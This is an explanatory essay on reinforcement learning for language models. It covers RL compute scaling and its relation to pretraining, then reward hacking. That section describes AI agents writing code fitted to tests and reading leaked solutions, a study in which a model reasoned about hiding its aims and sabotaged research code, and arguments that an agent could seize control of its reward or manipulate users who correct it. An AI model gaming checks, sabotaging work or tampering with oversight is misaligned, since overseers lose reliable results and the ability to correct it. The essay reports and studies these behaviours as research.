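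RL initially used much less computation than pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), or 3.75% of the computation used in pretraining. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much RL computation for o3 as for o1, and Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

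### How much one attempt can teach

A pass-or-fail reward answers a single yes-or-no question, so it gives the model at most one bit of information. The average is lower when the result is predictable. If the model succeeds with probability p, an attempt is worth

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This equals 1 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.08 when one attempt in a hundred succeeds, because a failure was almost certain anyway. Problems that the model solves about half the time therefore provide the most information per attempt.

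Ord estimates that the shift from pretraining to RL cuts the information a model can learn from per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. In pretraining, a token that the model gave a probability of one half carries one bit, and a less expected token carries more. At one bit per token, 23,000 tokens of text carry 23,000 bits. When DeepSeek's R1 writes an answer of that length to a competition problem, a pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit. The gap is wider for longer tasks because the model has to write more tokens for each pass-or-fail result.

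However, bits measure how unpredictable a signal is, not how useful it is. Much of the unpredictability in ordinary text comes from details such as a writer's choice between two synonyms or the name of a minor character. A reward measures whether the model's own attempt worked. For R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers, the accuracy reward supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte, yet the model's AIME score rose about fivefold.

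So little information could change so much because the base model already knew a lot of mathematics. One bit can help a model choose between two methods it already has, and that choice then affects thousands of later answers. Rewards are a very inefficient way to teach facts. A model that had never seen a certain ten-digit telephone number would need billions of pass-or-fail guesses to find it, but could learn it from one line of text. Ord's gap is a good reason to do pretraining first, but we can't infer from it how much a developer gains from additional RL afterwards, which has to be measured.

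### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues made the first large systematic attempt to measure it, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after computation C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

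A model with R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours scores 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.40 after 1,000 GPU-hours. It scores 0.2 + 0.4/1.1 = 0.56 after 10,000 hours and 0.60 after 100,000. The first tenfold increase adds 16 percentage points. The second adds only about 3, although it takes ten times as many additional GPU-hours.

A different training method might have a ceiling of 0.7 but need 3,000 hours to get halfway. It would score 0.33 after 1,000 hours and look clearly worse. By 10,000 hours it would be slightly ahead, at 0.58, and by 100,000 hours it would lead by 0.69 to 0.60. Khatri and colleagues found real cases in which the method that did better with little computing power had the lower ceiling. A laboratory that compares methods only in short runs can easily choose the wrong one.

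Some apparently minor details changed the ceiling on performance. Developers usually generate answers with one program and train on them with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training update, as in PPO, divides one probability by the other, so small mismatches can harm training. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The choice of training objective and the number of answers per step also affected it. Several popular techniques, such as ordering problems by difficulty or penalising long answers, mostly changed how fast the model improved and barely changed the ceiling.

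The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained the model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Developers had long been able to make such forecasts for pretraining, and a company about to spend heavily on RL would want them too.

The formula applies to one model practising repeatedly on one set of training problems, about 52,000 in this case. With the model and problems fixed, extra computation eventually brings almost no improvement. Further progress needs a better model, new problems or a better method. When Khatri and colleagues used a larger model, the ceiling rose.

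Several companies and researchers reported in 2026 that RL gains follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computation:

R(C) = R₀ + b log₁₀(C / C_ref)

where C_ref is a reference amount of computation. Each tenfold increase then adds the same amount, b, with no ceiling in sight. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce steady gains of this kind over many thousands of steps, and Meta reported a similar line for its Muse Spark model.

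The straight line and the S-curve conflict less than they seem to, since the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs and could hardly tell them apart. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on programming levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Both formulas predicted scores less accurately on programming and planning tests than on mathematics tests. A straight line must fail eventually, because no model can solve more than 100% of a test, so reported log-linear gains mostly mean that the run ended before scores began to level off.

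### Ord's argument that RL scales badly

In October 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that developers had nearly used up the gains that took little computation. He compared two ways of using computation to improve a reasoning model: giving it more RL during training, or letting it think for longer each time someone uses it.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included charts of accuracy on AIME problems against the amount of thinking and the amount of RL training. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much thinking, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL training. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell that both were logarithmic and covered about the same range. The RL line was half as steep, so the same improvement required twice as many tenfold increases. By this estimate, going from 20% to 80% through training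 alone takes 10,000 times as much RL.

Ord checked the figure against OpenAI's launch of o3, where a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised scores on a version of the AIME test from about 26% to 88%. He also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which was trained with ten times as much RL compute. This roughly fits his rule, since three is close to the square root of ten.

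Scaling up RL at first added little to the total computation used in training, because RL began as a tiny part of it. If o1's RL used 1% as much computation as its pretraining, ten times as much RL would raise the total from 1.01 times the computation of pretraining to 1.1 times. But xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4's RL had used about as much computation as its pretraining. Another tenfold increase in RL would then raise the total from 2 times the computation of pretraining to 11 times, which is 5.5 times as much. Each tenfold increase after that would multiply the total by between nine and ten.

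Ord then estimated how much more RL it would take to match the improvement from one early GPT model to the next, a step that used about 100 times more pretraining. Earlier work suggested that such a step improves results about as much as 1,000 times more thinking, which by his rule would require a million times more RL. He concluded that developers could perhaps afford one more tenfold increase in RL. After that, they would mainly have to improve results by letting models think for longer, which adds to the cost of every use.

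*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, replied that there was too little evidence for the 10,000-fold figure. Ord had read slopes from a few points on unnumbered charts, and all his training curves came from one company. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO on comparable tests, though with far less computation than o1 or o3 used. If OpenAI found an improvement of that size, a 100-fold increase in computation would achieve what Ord thought required a 10,000-fold increase.

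Epoch AI considers such progress likely, because OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the budget. Since then, developers have also put much of their effort into extending RL to new subjects, which AIME scores don't measure. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that models often need long outputs to benefit from RL, but it expects the cost of those outputs to fall. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to do the same, at about a third of the cost despite its higher price per token.

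The amount of computation used for RL is uncertain too. Ord reported a common belief that o3's RL used much less computation than its pretraining, which he put at about 10²⁵ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. But Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that o3's RL used about as much as the pretraining of GPT-4. When outsiders' estimates differ this much, they can't calculate the returns from RL precisely. Ord's simpler point holds up better. Once RL uses as much computation as pretraining, increasing it further adds substantially to the total.

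### Pretraining picks up again

Ord also assumed that progress from scaling up pretraining had stalled, which would mean RL had to improve a base model that was no longer getting better. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show that this assumption was roughly right for OpenAI when he wrote, but was soon out of date.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave the company's record of how well its base models predict text in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from this kind of prediction. The measure is *log-perplexity*, also called *pretraining loss*, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower values mean better predictions.

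GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These numbers correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Even a small drop in the average can reflect much better predictions on hard tokens, because easy tokens leave a model little room to improve.

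METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked at when the improvement happened. Its paper *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the jump. OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small sample of its own code. It also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and losses per token aren't directly comparable if each token covers more text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions this problem and reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it himself. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the jump but thinks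 OpenAI was catching up. In gw's view, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, improvement wouldn't continue at the same rate.

The chart also doesn't show how much computation the improvement took, and Raschka would have liked to see loss plotted against computation instead of dates. Anthropic provided part of that information on 4 December, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people overestimate the computation behind its models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that some took much less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that these included models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish credits better algorithms, rather than just more computation, with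 much of the recent gain in ability.

That is a problem for any argument that extends a fixed curve, including Ord's. An algorithm that halves the computation needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, and McCandlish expects AI to do more of the work of finding such algorithms. Better training data can also reduce the computation needed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the proportions may differ in frontier models.

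### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

If better pretraining also makes RL more effective, the two stages complement each other. Testing this on large models would be extremely expensive, so Shen, Li and colleagues used chess instead in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026).

Researchers pretrained language models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human chess games. The models then learned to imitate written-out lines of analysis made up entirely of chess moves. Finally, they practised on puzzles with GRPO, earning a reward of 1 if every move of the solution was right and 0 otherwise. The researchers stopped pretraining at different points and spent the rest of each computing budget on RL, and so found which split produced the best player.

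When the compute budget was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, because RL achieved little with a weak starting model. The best share for RL grew with the budget. For models with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32%. A formula fitted to all the runs gave a best share of about 20% at the budget where the best model size was 50 million parameters, and 28% at the budget where it was 680 million.

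Pretraining also predicted how well RL would work. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL. In the longest runs, ranking the models by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by final score. Models that had seen more games improved faster as RL continued. The pattern held for a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text and stopped at 14 points.

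The best way to divide computing power between pretraining and RL depends on whether the developer wants the model to succeed on a single attempt (pass@1) or at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16). RL reliably raised pass@1, but for larger models, further pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that the model had almost never played, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

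These results suggest that progress need not end when the RL curve flattens. A developer who reaches the ceiling can improve the base model and restart RL from a higher level, with faster gains. But the 28% figure is not a reliable guide for other projects. The largest simulated budget was 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶, and chess puzzles have clear rewards and short solutions. A company that trains agents to repair software also has to pay for tests and simulated computers, which a count of arithmetic operations doesn't include.

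### Did RL cause the faster progress since 2024?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the second half of 2024, around the time OpenAI released o1, the best models' scores began to rise about twice as fast as before. METR's estimates of *time horizons* show a similar change. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For recent models, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year.

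OpenAI's loss figures are the best evidence that RL was responsible, because they allow a comparison between models with nearly the same pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to RL. Mowshowitz concludes more broadly that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, must have come after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, because pretraining loss barely changed over that period.

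But pretraining loss doesn't separate RL from everything else that happens after pretraining. Epoch AI notes that within a few months developers used more RL, had models write out their reasoning, and let them use more computation per answer. Ord had calculated that most of the gain in the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in his example, and less from RL at a fixed length. But that division depends partly on how the gain is attributed. RL made the long reasoning productive, so a developer couldn't have achieved the same gain by telling the base model to write more.

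Progress didn't accelerate at all on one test, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. This would be consistent with RL having caused the acceleration, but mainly on the kinds of task that developers trained for. It would be almost as consistent with the extra computation per answer having caused it, since WeirdML limits that too.

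Outsiders can check whether the pattern holds beyond OpenAI by studying models with downloadable weights. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026) compared open reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on Epoch's index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress in open models therefore came from something other than lower pretraining loss. RL is an obvious candidate, as are longer reasoning and imitation of stronger models.

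Progress in Anthropic's models sped up later, towards the end of 2025, and the cause is disputed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a METR investigation of the company. On her reading, Anthropic's progress is already at least twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because AI now does a lot of the work. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, offers the simpler explanation that Anthropic may just have begun large-scale RL for reasoning later than OpenAI. The blogger argues that each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and that nobody credits AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 because they weren't good enough then.

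The similar factors are suggestive, but nostalgebraist admits that the data are sparse and noisy. Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation works only if the company waited months before greatly expanding its RL. Both accounts could be partly right, since AI systems that speed up research can also speed up work on RL. The later gains are also harder to trace to a single stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve, which falls over time like OpenAI's. OpenAI's base models were also improving quickly from early 2026, so the comparison that singled out training after pretraining in GPT-4o and o3 no longer works for the newest models.

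## Reward hacking: high scores without the intended result

More computing power gives an RL agent more chances to find whatever earns the most reward, which isn't always what its designer wanted. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, an agent might write answers that flatter a rater, or programs that pass only a weak set of tests.

### Why the learning rule produces it

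The policy-gradient update does not depend on why the designer chose the reward. When tests determine the reward, the update gives equal weight to two programs that pass the same tests, even if only one of them works.

Suppose a coding model can respond to a task in two ways. Honest code attempts the whole task and passes the tests 30% of the time. Fitted code returns the outputs those tests check for, so it passes 90% of the time but fails on any other input. At the start of training, the model writes fitted code in 10% of its answers. The average reward is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. With that as the baseline, the average advantage is 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06 for honest code and 0.9 − 0.36 = +0.54 for fitted code, so training makes honest code less likely.

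For a simple softmax policy with a step size of 1, fitted code makes up more than half of the answers after 12 average updates and about 90% after 22. By then the pass rate has risen from 36% to 84%. If the only programs that really work are the honest ones that pass, the share of working programs has fallen from 27% to 3%, though a developer who watched only the pass rate would think the training had gone very well.

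The outcome depends on which approach scores better. The same rule would favour honest code if it passed 95% of the time, or if the developer added hidden tests that cut the fitted code's pass rate to 5%. Reward hacking is therefore most likely when the task is hard for the model and the check is weak. A more capable model solves more tasks honestly but also finds more weaknesses in the checks, so we can't tell from the learning rule alone whether progress will make the problem better or worse.

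The best-known early case is from a boat-racing game. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. It scored highly without racing well, although the score had seemed a reasonable measure of racing skill.

### When a proxy reward is safe

A reward that stands in for what the designer really wants is a *proxy*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when training on a proxy can never make things worse. They call two rewards *hackable* if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

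J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, the rewards disagree about which policy is better. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change that improves the proxy can't reduce the true return.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

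The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can randomize its actions. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, for a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. Another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, for a proxy return of 0.4 and a true return of 1.4. The first policy scores higher on the proxy even though its true return is lower.

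Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Their first theorem applies when the set of possible policies contains an *open set*, which roughly means that every action's probability can move a little in either direction. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward defines a direction in which the return rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. Restricting the choice to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't prevent this, because that set also contains an open set.

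The second theorem is more encouraging, because it guarantees that any finite list of policies has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. Even when such a proxy exists, a designer still has to find it. Both theorems assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

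A hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. The definition counts every pair of policies that the rewards rank differently, including pairs that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, and so would get a low proxy return but a high true one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict test, under which hacking occurs when the policy trained on the proxy has a lower true return than the policy it started from, so an imperfect proxy can still be useful. In experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, training on deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to restrict which policies an agent can adopt or limit how hard training optimises the proxy, which is the purpose of a KL penalty.

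### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues started with a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through invented documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to make the program exit early with the signal that normally means every test has passed.

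The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training, tests showed it misbehaving more in other ways that had not been rewarded. In half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its true aims. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect. Ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

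Stopping the model from cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour, and so did using more varied situations in the RLHF. A third change, *inoculation prompting*, added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. A plausible explanation is that cheating is associated with other bad conduct in human writing, so reinforcing one strengthens the other, and that permission to cheat weakens this association.

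The experiment made cheating unusually easy to learn. The researchers told the model about the tricks, which removed most of the need to discover them by trial and error, and they picked tasks where the tricks worked. The rates in the experiment therefore don't indicate how often released models behave this way, but the experiment does show that a flaw in a coding reward can affect much more than coding.

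### How often frontier models do it

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI examined 3,810 successful attempts at benchmark tasks. They confirmed a violation only if the record showed a specific trick, evidence that the agent had chosen it knowingly, and a link between the trick and the grade. The table gives results for SWEBench Pro, a set of software tasks.

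| Model | Developer | Passed tasks compared | Share with confirmed hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 49 | 24% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 49 | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 96 | 0% |

The agents often found the reference solution in the project's stored version history. Access to that history and to the internet varied between tests, so we can't conclude from the table that one model is more honest than another. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 cheated on 67% and Fable 5.1 on 11%, so the drop isn't just a result of counting different tasks. Hacking also explains part of Fable 5's higher score, since it cheated on 12 of the 13 additional tasks it passed.

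Blocking one route to the hidden answers often left another open, so Luo and colleagues had to test each repair by trying new attempts as well as replaying the original trick. In three case studies, no attempt reached the answers once the final repairs were in place.

An agent's intent is hard to judge from a record of its actions. For *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) therefore added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, and used software to record whether the agent opened the files. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions lowered Sol's rate to 15.9%, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. When the prompt explicitly prohibited reading the folder, Sol's rate was 0% and Gemini's was 16.3%.

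Some of the cases without a warning are arguably not cheating, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid opening them. In one task, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to start again without them. With the general warning, agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, which fits the worked example of honest and fitted code.

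A model's rate of reward hacking varies with the test. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other reward-hacking benchmarks. The models hacked 78 to 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating, but at most 2% on EvilGenie.

Comparing related models gives a better idea of what RL contributes. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek's R1-Zero had the highest rate of reward hacking among the models tested, at 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) contrasts this with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model, and calls the difference suggestive. But the two models' later training differed in several ways. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same benchmark, so extensive post-training doesn't necessarily produce a high rate.

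### Does reward become the goal?

A model that copies a leaked answer might be trying to finish the task, please the user or obtain the reward itself. The last is the most worrying, because a system that pursued reward for its own sake would have a reason to take control of whatever supplies it.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would tamper with the process that delivers its reward. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from its experience so far whether the reward is the number on the box or the number the camera reads. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match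 the number on the paper. From then on, the best way to collect reward is to control what the camera reads and prevent anyone from interfering.

Cohen goes through six assumptions behind the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when uncertain and understands the value of information.
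3. It doesn't consider the camera explanation far less likely than the box explanation from the start.
4. It can test the two explanations cheaply.
5. Its available actions include some way to gain lasting control over its reward.
6. It can outdo the people who try to stop it.

Some agents don't satisfy these assumptions. The third fails for a chess program, because the explanation that winning produces reward is much simpler than one that involves a computer somewhere on Earth. The fourth fails for an agent that maximizes only its next few rewards, because experiments would take up too much of that short period.

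Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the premise that a trained system will mainly try to get reward. In a policy-gradient method, the reward changes the network's parameters and so strengthens the processing that led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's ability to recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. If the robot later learns what the button does, it may not want to press it. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead of rubbish. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected for reproductive success but didn't produce people whose main aim is to reproduce as much as possible.

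Turner limits his claim to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which don't plan with a model of the world. He also assumes that the robot doesn't press the button by chance early in training, since that would reinforce pressing it. He therefore recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands its effects. His argument also depends on thoughts about reward playing little part in the agent's early successes.

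Paul Christiano, who led the early work on human preferences, objected in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that once a system understands its situation well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should select for it. In the coding example, a model that aims to pass the tests scores higher wherever passing them differs from completing the task. Cohen makes the related point in his interview with Hear This Idea that an agent playing one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat the score as evidence of what it should be doing. He doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to get reward.

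The two sides partly describe different systems. Cohen starts with an idealised agent that plans to maximise future reward, while Turner describes the habits that training produces in a network. But a network trained with PPO could learn to plan, so the training method doesn't determine which description will fit.

Anthropic's inoculation result supports part of Turner's case. Models rewarded for the same cheating behaved very differently in other situations depending on one line in the prompt, so the reward alone didn't determine what they came to pursue. But a language model has already been trained on text about rewards before RL begins, so RL could reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. Turner said he hadn't yet analysed the effect of pretraining.

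Agents investigate how they are scored, which is part of what Cohen's first assumption requires. In an August 2026 report, summarised in Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI agents had made sustained efforts to learn how their evaluation was scored and to get around the scoring. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that models playing the word game Wordle often needed several games to discover a hidden file with the answer. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again.

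However, none of these results distinguishes a desire for reward from a desire to succeed at the task by any available means. Turner suggests a sharper test, which is whether the agent would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Reward hacking remains a problem either way, because the training update reinforces code fitted to the tests whatever the model was aiming for.

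### Rewards that users keep correcting

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a reward that changes as people discover its faults. They want agents to learn mainly from measured results, such as exam marks or heart rate, instead of from raters who judge an action before anyone knows its effects. They accept that a single fixed measure doesn't seem to suit a general assistant that has to follow many users' wishes. In their proposal, a neural network turns the user's goal and the available measurements into a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and that feedback adjusts the network. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

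Suppose that users inspect the programs in the coding example and cancel the reward whenever they catch fitted code. If they catch a share d of the fitted programs that pass, fitted code earns 0.9 × (1 − d) on average. Once d is more than two-thirds, this is less than the 0.3 that honest code earns, so users can turn training back towards honest code without catching every case.

But the share that users catch will change. Suppose they always spot crude fitted code but notice a subtler kind only 10% of the time. Crude code now earns 0, honest code 0.3 and subtle code 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Training will favour the subtle kind if the model ever produces it, so the corrections select for hacks that users miss. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a similar difficulty for any learned reward, since training moves the model's text further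 and further from the examples the reward model learned from.

Correction also gives the agent a reason to influence the person who provides it. A fitness assistant could raise its user's reported satisfaction by improving their health or by persuading them to expect less. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* cites an algorithm whose reward depended indirectly on a user entering the right password. The algorithm was supposed to ask for the password, but its reward gave it an incentive to tell the user the password. The paper shows that an agent can't manipulate a learning process that its actions can't influence. That condition is unlikely to hold when the agent learns from a user who talks to it every day.

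Cohen considers a button that people press to tell the agent that a reward was wrong. The agent could conclude that its reward is whatever the camera records, as long as nobody presses the button. It would then have a reason to keep people away from the button. Cohen thinks such signals might still help if they made the camera explanation so complicated that the agent never seriously considered it, but he regards this as an open question.

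*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a more limited guarantee. Under the conditions of its theorem, the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a chosen reference policy. This rules out hacking in the weaker sense of *Correlated Proxies*, but a rise in the repaired reward may still not improve the true reward.

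Silver and Sutton's proposal therefore shifts much of the problem from designers, who no longer have to write the right reward in advance, to users, who have to notice when the current reward has gone wrong. This is often realistic for a fitness plan, since a user can feel the results and change the plan. It is much harder if the agent's mistakes look like successes or do permanent damage before anyone can correct the reward.

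## Starting from human text or from experience alone

Researchers who call reinforcement learning central to general AI mean different things by it. Richard Sutton sees intelligence as pursuing goals by learning from what happens, so in his view a system that doesn't learn this way lacks most of it, however well it writes. David Silver wants experience to replace human data as the source of a machine's knowledge. The large laboratories use RL to improve models that have already learned from human text. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, gives reward only a small role in learning. These are the views of a few prominent people, some of whom have companies to fund, and we can't infer from them how opinion divides among specialists.

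### The Bitter Lesson

The case for experience usually starts with Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which covers 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but then general methods that could use more and more computing power, chiefly search and learning, overtook these programs. *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia, quotes the essay's conclusion that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation".

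*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), Sutton's 12-step programme, turns the lesson into a research policy. It prioritises ordinary experience over special training sets and human assistance because human input typically doesn't scale with computing power.

Both sides can claim language models as support. Patel pointed out to Sutton that people cite Sutton's essay to justify scaling up these models, since pretraining is the only method so far that has turned vast amounts of computation into knowledge of the world. Sutton told Sequoia that the models are both a positive and a negative example, because they made an enormous increase in computation possible but get their knowledge from people. He expects the finite supply of text to hold them back.

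The lesson is also a generalisation from history, and Sutton accepts that it may not hold for the next 70 years. He objects that researchers grow attached to prior knowledge and neglect learning, not that such knowledge is harmful in principle. The essay therefore gives a reason to expect learning from experience to work better in the end, but it doesn't show that human text is a bad place to begin.

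### "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into periods. In the era of simulation, RL systems mastered games with exact scores but couldn't cope with open-ended problems. In the era of human data, language models became far more general but, unlike AlphaZero, couldn't discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect the coming era of experience to combine generality with discovery.

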